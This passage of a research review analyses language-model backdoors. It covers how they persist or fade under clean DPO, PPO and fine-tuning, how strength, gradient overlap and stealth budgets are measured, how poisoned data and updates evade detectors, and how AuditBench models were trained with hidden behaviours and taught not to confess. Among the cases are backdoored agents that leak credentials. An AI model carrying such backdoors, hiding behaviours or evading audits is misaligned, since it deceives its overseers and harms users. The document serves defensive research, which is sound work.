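Timing favours the preference stage in all of these comparisons. ASR was measured at the end of DPO, when a backdoor from the supervised data had been through another stage of training and one from the preference data had not. The experiment shows which poison works best at the end of that pipeline, but not which backdoor is more persistent.

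### Whether clean training erased the backdoor

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor planted through the supervised data but does not remove it. They base this on the attack success rate, which is near zero after clean DPO or PPO but rises sharply when the preference data contain poison, even at doses that would have less effect alone.

However, the models in those runs had no clean preference training before they saw the new poisoned pairs, which were part of the same DPO stage that would otherwise have removed the backdoor. The new poison may have reactivated a dormant backdoor, but the result is equally consistent with clean DPO erasing a backdoor and poisoned pairs preventing the erasure. About 22 poisoned refusals evidently helped the later attack, but this is little evidence of what remains when the later data are clean.

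One experiment did test a cleaned model. The researchers poisoned the supervised data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with 5% poisoned reward data. This PPO step had brought out the backdoor in large models that skipped DPO, but it did not do so after clean DPO in either Llama or the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The result is evidence against a dormant backdoor that later poisoning can reactivate, but it is not decisive. Poisoning a reward model is a weak and indirect attack, so a faint remnant of the backdoor could have remained without responding to it.

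A run with two triggers gave a similar result. The supervised data contained one trigger and the preference data another, each in 1% of the relevant items. The researchers scored Llama's answers with a clean reward model, which gives harmful answers lower scores. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, −5.23 with the preference trigger and 0.44 with the supervised one. Teaching the model to obey the preference trigger therefore revived the supervised one only slightly, if at all.

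A direct test would measure how quickly the backdoor comes back. An experimenter would train two models on the same few triggered examples, one that had the backdoor and lost it, and one that never had it. If they need k₁ and k₀ examples to reach a chosen ASR, the ratio is

S = k₀ / k₁

A value near 1 suggests the backdoor is gone, and a value well above 1 suggests part of it remains. Sanderson and colleagues did not run this comparison, but *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports one for a chess skill. Models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned and then lost it.

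In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to backdoors in image classifiers. They briefly retrained models that defences had cleaned to a low ASR, using a small dataset with a few poisoned images. The backdoors came back quickly, with average recoveries of about 82% and 85% for two of the best defences. After the same retraining, ASR stayed low in models that had never had a backdoor and in models that had been cleaned using the real trigger with correct labels. Clean DPO did not expose the language models to the trigger, so by this analogy it would be more likely to hide a backdoor than to erase it.

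Evidence on DPO itself also suggests that it hides knowledge rather than removing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared ways of stopping a language model from giving certain information. Models trained with DPO, or trained to decline the questions, recovered almost all of the information within a few steps of related training, faster than models treated with methods designed to remove knowledge.

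Even when a behaviour returns after cleaning, it can be hard to tell whether the cleaning had only hidden it. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model to choose a wrong answer when the prompt hinted at it. Supervised training on correct answers cut the rate from 70.3% to 5.9%, and further training on unrelated reasoning problems raised it to 11.1%. The implanted behaviour might have resurfaced, or the model might have been returning to its original behaviour, since it had followed such hints 26.1% of the time before the implant. A relearning test therefore needs a comparison model that never had the implant.

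There may also be a middle case between deactivating a backdoor and erasing it. Huang and colleagues trained agents to announce that they had recognised a trigger before acting on it, which let them measure recognition and action separately. After some of the clean-up training, the agents still recognised the trigger every time but hardly ever carried out the malicious action. If clean DPO likewise leaves recognition intact but breaks its link to harmful answers, the backdoor would be partly deactivated and partly erased.

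### Why clean training removed one backdoor and not the other

The table compares the τ-Bench base-model attack with supervised poisoning followed by clean DPO. The two studies differed in most of the conditions that a matched-channel design would hold fixed.

| | Boisvert and colleagues | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Leaking data during a task | Answering harmful requests |
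| Poisoned examples | About 2,000, seen up to five times | 22 to 180, seen once |
| Later training | Correct tool use | Preferring harmless answers |
| Updates in later training | About 60 to 310 | About 2,700 |
| ASR afterwards | Above 90% | Near zero |

The content of the later training is probably a large part of the explanation. The preference pairs did not contain the trigger, but they taught the model to favour harmless answers over harmful ones, which is the opposite of the target behaviour. The tool-use examples never showed an agent declining to leak data, and an agent could leak data and still complete its task. Clean training therefore opposed the first backdoor but had little bearing on the second. In Souly and colleagues' study, simulated alignment also directly opposed the backdoor and likewise nearly removed it.

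The backdoors' strength before clean training could explain just as much. The τ-Bench models may have been trained on malicious behaviour 10,000 times, with up to five passes over about 2,000 poisoned examples, compared with 90 times for a model with 2% poisoned refusals. Both backdoors had an ASR above 90% before clean training, but ASR cannot show how much more strongly the first had been learned. The reinforcement-learning run weakens this explanation somewhat, because its backdoor came from only 200 examples and still did not fade.

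The amount of clean training also differed. Multiplying the number of updates by the peak learning rate gives a crude measure of how far training could move the weights. By that measure, clean DPO was more than 40 times as strong as the heaviest clean fine-tuning on τ-Bench. But this difference cannot fully explain the results. On WebArena, the clean fine-tuning used learning rates 10 to 20 times higher than on τ-Bench, and a full run over that dataset would come within about a factor of two of the DPO training. ASR still stayed at 100%, although that backdoor had also been trained on more than 11,000 poisoned examples.

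The type of training alone does not explain the difference. In Hu and colleagues' pipeline, an agent backdoor from pretraining text lost almost none of its effect during clean DPO, so DPO does not always remove backdoors. That backdoor made an agent run a command, and ordinary preference data do not discourage running commands or leaking data.

Swapping the later training between the two studies would separate these explanations. If the data-leaking backdoor survived preference training against harmful answers but was removed by training on pairs that penalised unrequested data transfers, the content of the training would be the main cause. If it survived both, the experimenter could repeat the test with a backdoor made from 100 poisoned examples instead of 2,000.

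## Matching implants for strength and stealth before safety training

The backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' agents and in Sanderson and colleagues' chat models had similar attack success rates (ASR) before clean training, but their starting strengths may have been very different. A matched experiment needs a measure of strength that can distinguish such backdoors. It also needs a stealth budget that is comparable across web pages, fine-tuning examples and model updates.

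### Strength that the success rate cannot show

After the trigger, a model gives the target output some probability p. The loss on that output is

L = −log p

so a lower loss means a stronger backdoor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two backdoors have mean losses of 0.001 and 0.03. These correspond to success probabilities of about 99.9% and 97%. In a test with 100 triggered prompts, the first would usually succeed every time and the second would fail about three times. That difference is hard to tell from chance. If the backdoors were equally strong and three failures occurred in total, all three would fall on the same model about a quarter of the time.

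Zhan and colleagues test their models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. This hides even more of the differences between backdoors. If the whole target output has a probability above 50%, so does every token in it, and greedy decoding is certain to produce it. Both invented backdoors would score 100%, as would one with a loss of 0.6 on every prompt, which is a probability of only 55%.

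### How clean training erodes a backdoor

Let θ be the model's weights, and let g_b and g_c be the gradients of the backdoor loss L_b and the clean training loss. One step of clean training with learning rate η changes the weights to

θ′ = θ − η g_c

A small change Δ in the weights changes the backdoor loss by about g_b · Δ, the sum of the products of matching entries. Substituting Δ = −η g_c gives

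L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − η g_b · g_c

If the dot product is negative, clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor, even though no training example contains the trigger. In a model with two weights, g_b = (0.4, −0.2) and g_c = (−0.3, 0.5) give a dot product of −0.22, so a clean training step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the backdoor loss by 0.0022.

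Starting strength affects both terms of the formula, because a stronger backdoor also has a smaller gradient. For a target of one token, g_b shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. It is therefore about 30 times smaller at 99.9% than at 97%, other things being equal. If nothing else about the gradients changes, each clean step lowers the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by the same amount. The two invented backdoors start with log-odds of 6.9 and 3.5. If each step takes off 0.01, they fade as follows:

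| Clean training steps | Stronger backdoor | Weaker backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 250 | 99% | 73% |
| 500 | 87% | 18% |
| 750 | 36% | 2% |

The gap grows from three percentage points to almost 70. If the two backdoors had been inserted through different channels, an experimenter who had checked only ASR would probably have attributed the difference to the channel. Real gradients change during training, so actual curves will be less regular than these.

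### Measurements on three coding agents

Zhan and colleagues also measure strength on a logarithmic scale, as S = −log L_b, with a tiny constant added to the loss for numerical stability. On this scale, the invented backdoors have strengths of 6.9 and 3.5. For the interaction between the gradients, they use

C = g_b · g_c / ‖g_b‖

which is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor gradient. This section calls it the gradient overlap.

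They inserted a backdoor into three coding agents. When the trigger appeared in a task description or in code the agent was reading, the agent uploaded a file of credentials to an attacker's server. Each agent then went through 3,000 updates of supervised training on successful coding sessions, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for fixing software bugs.

| Parameters | Strength S | Overlap C | ASR at the start | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
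|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 100% | 7% | 8% |

All three overlaps were negative, so the formula predicts the erosion that followed. The 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor and the least negative overlap, and it kept the most. With only three models of different sizes, this could be a coincidence.

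The flat results under reinforcement learning may mean that it preserves backdoors, or that this run changed the weights too little to remove one. Its peak learning rate was a hundredth of the rate used in supervised training, and it had a twentieth as many updates. Multiplying updates by learning rate gives a crude estimate that supervised training could move the weights about 2,000 times as far. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the session, ASR in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but six extra successes in 100 prompts could be due to chance.

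The content of the clean data mattered as well as the amount. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 sessions lowered ASR in the 7-billion-parameter model only from 20% to 17%. The researchers then switched to sessions the model had never seen, and 3,100 more updates lowered ASR to 2%. The new sessions recorded failed attempts at coding tasks, so novelty may not fully explain the drop. An experiment that gives all channels the same number of updates should also give them all the same data in the same order.

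In an earlier version of the experiment, ASR after the same supervised training procedure was 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one, compared with 20% and 8% in the main version. The main change was in how the researchers divided the data. In the earlier version, the sets used for insertion, clean training and testing partly overlapped, though few complete sessions appeared in more than one set. ASR can therefore vary this much even when the channel stays the same.

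### Varying strength and overlap separately

Zhan and colleagues used the earlier division of the data to compare variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in strength or mainly in overlap. When overlap was close to zero, ASR after supervised training ranged from 23% in the weakest variants to as high as 95% in the strongest.

They then compared variants within two narrow bands of strength, 12.8 to 13.0 and 14.5 to 14.8. In both bands, variants with a more positive overlap generally kept a higher ASR, though the curves had some dips. The average losses in these bands were below three millionths, so no practical number of test prompts could have distinguished the bands by ASR.

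The controls were approximate because both properties depend on the same weights. The researchers also measured overlap only at the start, and gradients can change direction over 3,000 updates. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* reports a similar pattern in a smaller comparison. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% where gradient similarity was 0.20 and stayed at 100% where it was 0.60.

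An experiment that compares channels should match strength but not overlap. If backdoors from pretraining text last longer because they sit in weights that safety training hardly changes, then the channel has its effect through overlap, and equalising overlap would remove the difference the experiment is meant to find. The experimenter should still measure overlap, since it could explain a difference in persistence.

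Some channels may also limit how strong a backdoor an attacker can build. Matching strength shows whether the channel matters among equally strong backdoors, but not which channel gives an attacker the most durable backdoor overall. To find that out, the experimenter would hold stealth fixed and let each attacker make its backdoor as strong as it could.

Matched backdoors should have matching loss distributions across prompts, not just equal mean losses. One backdoor might have a loss of 0.03 on every prompt, while another has a loss of 3 on one prompt in 100 and almost zero on the rest. Their means are equal, but the second nearly always fails on that one prompt. The losses should be measured on the same held-out prompts and with the same target text, since longer outputs have higher total losses. In every channel, the measurement has to come after the model has learned the chat format.

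### The cost of a stronger backdoor

More poisoned training can strengthen a backdoor, but it can also damage the model. Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before insertion and only 20 afterwards. A developer who ran that benchmark would probably have rejected the model.

The two smaller models solved no tasks before insertion and a few afterwards, presumably because the insertion data included normal coding sessions. Backdoored models should therefore be compared with a sham control, a model given the same extra training steps with harmless content in place of the implant. Comparing them with the original models would make it look as if the backdoor had improved the agent.

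*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found that training intensity can also change how easy a backdoor is to detect in small text classifiers. For one detector and dataset, the share of backdoored models caught ranged from 100% to 0%. Two kinds of model whose training stopped at the same attack success rate had losses of about 0.6 and 5.0 at the trigger. Adjusting a backdoor's strength can therefore change its stealth, so the experimenter has to recheck both after every adjustment.

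### What insertion changed in about 800 models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For every configuration, they also fine-tuned a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples. This is close to a sham control, although the clean models were trained on slightly fewer examples.

In a companion post, Hughes and colleagues say a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model keeps its capabilities and behaves reasonably apart from the backdoor. A backdoored model that failed an ordinary audit would never be put into use. The paper's definition of a stealthy backdoor is stricter, requiring that the change in behaviour be hard to notice, that the target behaviour be hard to elicit in an audit, and that only the intended trigger set it off.

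On average across four benchmarks, the backdoored models scored within about 2.5% of their clean controls. However, their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed from the controls' by about −7.5 to +10 points. The average can hide such a change, because a 10-point change on one of four benchmarks moves it by only 2.5 points. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, while those that made the model negative about a subject raised it, so averaging over target behaviours would also hide the change.

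Many models also responded to tokens other than the trigger. The researchers attached about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to test prompts. For a refusal-suppressing backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median token produced a harmful answer 53% of the time. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that labelled prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the tokens flipped the label. The planted trigger had the highest attack success rate in only 14 of 28 cases.

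A backdoor tied to one politician's name also responded to other politicians' names, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger set off the malicious behaviour.

The ordinary false trigger rate can miss this, because its test prompts contain no added words. Measuring a second rate, with random tokens and near-matches inserted, would reveal it. The second rate also helps in interpreting persistence. If the trigger succeeds 97% of the time and a random token 53%, only 44 percentage points depend on the trigger. Safety training that made the model more careful in general could then lower ASR substantially without changing the link between the trigger and the behaviour.

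This damage fits the researchers' view that low-effort fine-tuned implants are unrealistic. It also means that an unrestricted comparison could match a badly damaged fine-tuned model with an almost undamaged one from another channel. The result would be weak evidence about attacks that a developer might miss.

### Three meanings of equal stealth

The simplest stealth budget requires equal clean behaviour. For a set of tests j, a backdoored model M and its sham control M₀, the experimenter sets a limit τ in advance:

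maxⱼ | scoreⱼ(M) − scoreⱼ(M₀) | ≤ τ

Taking the largest difference, rather than the average, would have caught the TruthfulQA swings. Both kinds of false trigger rate also need limits. The limit τ cannot be much smaller than the noise in the tests. On a test of 800 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

This definition works for every channel because the tests apply to the finished model, however the backdoor got there. But backdoors that behave the same may not be equally hard to find for someone who can inspect the weights. Narrow fine-tuning can leave readable traces in a model's activations, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) concerns triggers that can be read from the weights of models whose clean accuracy has not dropped.

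A different approach is to give each attacker equal resources, such as the same number of poisoned documents or the same share of the data. Researchers have not settled whether to match the number or the share, even within one channel. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, an attack with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples, so the percentage seemed to matter instead.

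The same resources can also produce backdoors of different strength. In *ToxScreen*, the strongest backdoor for negative sentiment reached 85% ASR in one 4-billion-parameter model and 5% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Matching resources across channels is even harder, because there is no common measure for 250 web pages and control of one block of a model's layers.

The remaining option is to equalise the chance that each channel's normal inspection catches the attack. This comes closest to an attacker's actual problem, but the inspections cover very different things.

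Developers usually filter pretraining text for quality and duplication, but these filters may do little against poisoned data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three published sets of poisoned data and their clean counterparts through several filtering pipelines, and the survival rates of poisoned and clean data never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. Developers might screen fine-tuning data with guard models, whose detection rates on poisoned agent data ranged from zero to 69% in Boisvert and colleagues' tests.

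In shared training, the inspector looks at updates. According to *FedLNS* (2026), existing defences use the distances between updates, their size (norm), or how they cluster, but honest updates vary so much that they can hide a malicious one. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a real run in which participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. A validator measured how much each sampled participant's update reduced the loss on small batches of data. Participants received a negative score if their updates helped more on random data than on their assigned data. The system also rescaled updates relative to the median norm so that no single participant could dominate.

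### A common false-alarm rate

A perplexity filter gives each document a score for how unlikely its text is. A norm check gives each update a length. Nobody can say whether a document with a perplexity of 300 is more suspicious than an update 1.8 times the median size, because the two scores have no unit in common. Setting both detectors to the same false-alarm rate provides one. If s is a detector's score, the experimenter chooses a threshold t for each channel such that

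P( s(clean) > t ) = 5%

and accepts an attack only if

P( s(tampered) > t ) ≤ 10%

Both quantities are probabilities, whatever the detector measures. A detector that guessed at random would catch 5% of attacks at this threshold, so the budget lets inspection do at most twice as well as guessing. With invented figures:

| Channel | Score | Threshold with 5% false alarms | Attacks caught | Within budget |
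|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Perplexity | 300 | 6% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning data | Guard model's probability of "unsafe" | 0.42 | 9% | Yes |
| Training updates | Size relative to the median | 1.8 | 24% | No |

Here the experimenter would have to make the tampered updates less conspicuous, for example by shrinking them, and then measure the backdoor's strength again.

There is some precedent for this. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) calibrated one of its data defences to a 5% false-positive rate on clean data. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports both the share of poisoned examples caught and the share of clean examples wrongly removed, which exposes filters that catch poison only by discarding a lot of data. One filter in its tests caught 46.9% of the poison on average but also removed 23.0% of the clean examples.

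Other common measures carry over less well between channels. *SENTINEL* reports precision, the share of flagged participants who were malicious, in tests where a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. Precision depends on how common bad items are as well as on the detector. A check that catches 80% of bad items and wrongly flags 3% of good ones has a precision of 90% when a quarter of the items are bad, but the same check has a precision under 3% when only one in 1,000 is bad, as might happen in a poisoned corpus.

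AUROC, which measures ranking, avoids that problem but does not measure performance at the threshold in use. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) tested a filter for poisoned documents in systems that look up text before answering. A small change to the poison lowered AUROC from 0.953 to 0.758 and raised the share of poisoned documents that the filter missed from 19% to 76%. Of 21 published evaluations of such defences, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they used.

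"Caught" also has to mean the same thing in every channel. If a filter flags 10% of 250 poisoned documents and 5% of a million clean ones, it removes about 25 poisoned documents along with 50,000 clean ones, so nobody learns of the attack. In a shared run with 20 participants, one flagged update might get the attacker banned. It is fairer to score each insertion attempt as a whole and count it as caught if the inspection raises an alarm that someone would investigate. For a dataset, the alarm could be an unusually large number of flagged documents compared with clean datasets of the same size.

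An experimenter needs 29 independent insertion attempts to show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is below 10%, even if inspection catches none of them. Most attempts with poisoned data can stop before training, because that is when the data is screened, but every attempt with tampered updates requires at least part of a training run.

Matching implants only on detection could make the comparison partly a measure of how well developers inspect each channel today. If corpus filters barely respond to poison, as *Anti-AI in the Wild* suggests, the 10% limit hardly restricts an attacker who poisons pretraining text, while a good check on updates might severely restrict a tamperer. The best budget therefore combines equal detection with equal clean behaviour, which limits the damage even where inspection is weak. The experimenter can record the attacker's resources without trying to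 equalise them.

### A formal version of the budget

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn stealth into a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker first chooses a distribution D of inputs and an ordinary function f that answers 0 or 1. Chance then selects the trigger x* from D. Finally, the attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that satisfies

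P( f*(x) ≠ f(x) ) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which. The number ε limits changes in behaviour, so it is a stealth budget of the first kind. The defender's chance of winning measures detection. A detector that flags 5% of the ordinary cases and 10% of the triggered ones would win with probability ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.10 = 52.5%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

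For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(dε) )

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The number d is the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Defence works reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

A tighter limit on changed behaviour thus helps the defender. If a function departs from f almost nowhere except at the trigger, random samples of its answers will rarely include a changed one. The defender can use these samples to predict the answer on the suspicious input, repeat this with fresh samples, and take a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. For this to work when d is 1,000, ε has to be far below one in 1,000. For a class as rich as large neural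 networks, the limit would be too small to be much use in practice.

The defender's computing power also matters. Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that if the attacker can choose any circuit of reasonable size, no efficient defender can reliably do better than guessing. The attacker scrambles the function so that such a defender cannot tell from the code which input it treats differently.

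The game needs a random trigger because if the attacker could pick it, the original and backdoored functions could play symmetrical roles, leaving the defender no way to tell them apart. A matched experiment has a similar reason to draw its triggers at random from a common pool and use each one in every channel. Otherwise, a researcher could give one channel a trigger that happens to suit it.

The game does not model the channel, because the attacker chooses f* directly and the defender learns nothing about how it was constructed. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying versions that give the defender more information about the function's construction. Screening the training text or the updates would provide such information.

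*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the formal limits depend on the channel used to insert the backdoor. Kaneko considers triggers that follow a rule, such as a style of writing, rather than a fixed phrase. If the training procedure learns the rule only from the labels on poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover it. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. The known backdoors with cryptographic protection avoid this limit because the attacker sets the weights or the randomness of training directly.

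The result assumes that the defender has obtained representative examples of triggered inputs, and it concerns recovering the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. The limit may also apply to some tampered updates. Ersoy and colleagues' attacker prepared the weight change by training a private copy on poisoned examples, so Kaneko's argument seems to apply to that backdoor too, even though it entered the shared run through the weights.

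## One hidden behaviour trained in two ways: AuditBench

Two models can have the same hidden behaviour and still differ in how easily an investigator discovers it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) implanted each of 14 behaviours in a language model in two ways, by training it either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it. An automated investigator then tried to identify each model's hidden behaviour. Its success depended heavily on the training, although the implanting method is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

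### Fourteen behaviours, four versions of each

The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model, and trained it to play a fictional AI model called PRISM-4. The hidden behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most are not backdoors in the strict sense, because they appear across a broad topic or in most conversations. "Contextual optimism" comes closest, because the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

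For the transcript method, the researchers had another model act out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations, and added 3,000 ordinary ones. For the document method, they generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. After training on these documents, the model shows the behaviour when its instructions say it is PRISM-4.

Many of the models readily admitted to their behaviour when asked, which would have made them too easy to audit. The researchers therefore trained them not to confess, using conversations in which an automated questioner had pressed a model to do so. They did this in two ways. Supervised training taught the models to imitate answers with the confession edited out. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a preference-based method, used the edited answers as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones, and it suppressed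 confessions more effectively. Combining the 14 behaviours with two implanting methods and two kinds of anti-confession training gives 56 models.

### How the investigator worked

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It was told that PRISM-4 had a planted behaviour, but not what the behaviour was. It could always chat with PRISM-4, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrowed its findings to at most ten predictions. A separate language model rejected predictions that were too vague and counted the run as a success if any prediction described the true behaviour.

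Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each of 13 tool configurations, including chat alone, for a total of 224 runs per configuration on each of the four groups of models. Repeating the runs averages out chance variation in the investigation but not in the training, because each group has only one model for each behaviour.

Every target had a planted behaviour, so the scores do not measure false alarms. An investigator with ten predictions may sometimes name a common fault, such as flattery, without evidence. Scoring the predictions for one model against another model's behaviour would give a rough estimate of how often that happens. Without that estimate, the success rates cannot be used as detection rates in a stealth budget that fixes the false-alarm rate.

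### Discovery depended on training and on the tool

Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with supervised anti-confession training, and in 22.2% of runs on transcript-trained models with preference-based anti-confession training. The two groups differ in both implanting method and anti-confession training, so the gap of 29 percentage points can't be attributed to the implanting method alone.

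Comparing models with the same supervised anti-confession training isolates the implanting method better. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 40.2% of runs on document-trained models and about 34% on transcript-trained ones. With the five tools that read or alter a model's internal activity, its success rate averaged 46.9% on document-trained models and again about 34% on transcript-trained ones.

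Those interpretability tools helped with only one of the four groups:

| Implanting method | Anti-confession training | Average change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Preference-based | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Supervised | Less than 1 point |
| Transcripts | Preference-based | −3.8 points |

The hardest group was the transcript-trained models with preference-based training. On these models, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. A tool can hurt the investigation by producing false leads. For example, when one tool pushed the model's activations towards honesty, the model often reported faults it did not have.

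Part of this failure may come from how AuditBench tuned the tools. It used 12 of the models, which covered both implanting methods but only supervised anti-confession training, so the tools may suit those models better than the ones with preference-based training.

The most successful tool had the model continue up to 100 plain-text prompts at a time, outside the chat format. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two document-trained groups but brought much smaller gains on transcript-trained models. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4's faults may write more such text, which reveals the behaviour. The tool thus exploits the format of the training data, and it might reveal much less about a model trained on documents that demonstrate a behaviour without describing it.

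For contextual optimism, a different tool worked almost equally well on both kinds of model. It had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator could then test how the model treated such users. Among models with supervised anti-confession training, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained model. A similar tool might expose a backdoor's trigger if the model had learned to predict both the triggered prompts and the answers.

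Later tools have had higher success rates. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved version of the honesty tool, which found the behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs on the document-trained models, compared with about 35% to 39% for the original version in the same comparison. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of added weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. This tool's average success rate across all 56 models was 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

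*WaXup* (2026) improves on that kind of self-description, and tests it on versions of the benchmark built from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gains it reports, in percentage points and as proportions, imply the following approximate success rates:

| Implanting method | Anti-confession training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | 19% | 23% |
| Transcripts | Supervised | 18% | 23% |
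| Transcripts | Preference-based | 17% | 24% |

With this tool, the implanting method made almost no difference. How hard a behaviour is to discover therefore depends on the combination of training and tool, so a ranking of channels found with one detector might not appear with another.

### What the two methods had in common

The two methods used very different datasets but the same base model, behaviours and fine-tuning settings, including one pass over the data in batches of eight.

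| | Transcripts | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 6,000 | 40,000 |
| Share concerned with the behaviour | Half | All |
| Approximate weight updates | 750 | 5,000 |
| Form of the evidence | Demonstrations | Descriptions |

Document-trained models might be easier to audit because of the descriptions, the greater amount of training or the lack of ordinary data, and the design cannot separate these explanations. The anti-confession training also made the two methods harder to compare. It included 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour for every model, so the document-trained models had also learned from demonstrations before the investigator examined them.

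The researchers also did not equalise how strongly the models showed their behaviours. They tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to provoke its behaviour and confirmed that it scored above the untrained Llama model, but the rates varied. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) later screened Qwen versions trained on transcripts with preference-based anti-confession training and used only seven, chosen for how clearly they showed their behaviour compared with the original Qwen model.

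A model that shows a behaviour only weakly can seem to be hiding it well. In a hypothetical example, one model shows its behaviour in 20% of relevant conversations and another in 5%. After ten relevant conversations with each, an investigator has an 89% chance of having seen the behaviour at least once in the first model and a 40% chance in the second. That gap would appear even if the models were equally good at hiding what they had learned.

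Even when Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk, its strength and the training method the same, changing how they generated the training data altered how easily interpretability tools found the quirk. This supports the view that training affects discovery, but it also suggests that "documents" and "transcripts" are too broad as categories, since two sets of transcripts can produce different results.

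One arm of such an experiment can easily acquire an unrelated flaw, as an error in the benchmark's data shows. In the original preference-based training, about 11% of the examples taught the model to write the user's next message as part of its own answer. The worst-affected model did so in 66.3% of responses on a test for this fault. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models, which reduced the figure to 0.6%, and reran their experiments. A sham control, trained against confession in the same way but with no hidden behaviour, would have shown the same fault, which would have pointed to the training as the cause.

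### Why the documents are not corpus poisoning

Like corpus poisoning, the document method trains a model to predict ordinary-looking text. But its 40,000 documents made up the whole dataset, whereas poisoned documents are a tiny share of a pretraining corpus. AuditBench also trained the model on these documents after pretraining and chat training, so neither stage could have removed the behaviour.

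Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, tested how much this late timing matters. They retrained four of the benchmark's behaviours from the same kind of documents, but trained the pretrained base model instead of the finished chat model. They then added the resulting weight change Δ to the chat model, a procedure they call grafting:

θ_graft = θ_chat + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_chat − θ_base)

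The last term is the change that ordinary chat training had already made to the base model. Grafting therefore imitates training a model on the documents first and on chat afterwards, without repeating the chat training.

Late training, the usual method, did more collateral damage than grafting. On average, the late-trained Qwen models gave a 53% probability that the fictional Tyrell Corporation was real, compared with 18% for the grafted models and 3% for the untouched model. In the Llama models, late training also produced much stronger behaviour at first, with an average score of 74.6 out of 100 against 42.5 for grafting. Preference-based anti-confession training, which again included demonstrations, narrowed that gap to about two points, but even then the late-trained models were more likely to treat made-up companies and products as real.

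Grafting cannot show whether a behaviour learned before chat training would survive it. Real chat training would start from θ_base + Δ, and its gradients could weaken the new behaviour. Grafting instead adds a weight change that developers computed without the documents, so chat training never acts on the learned behaviour.

### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

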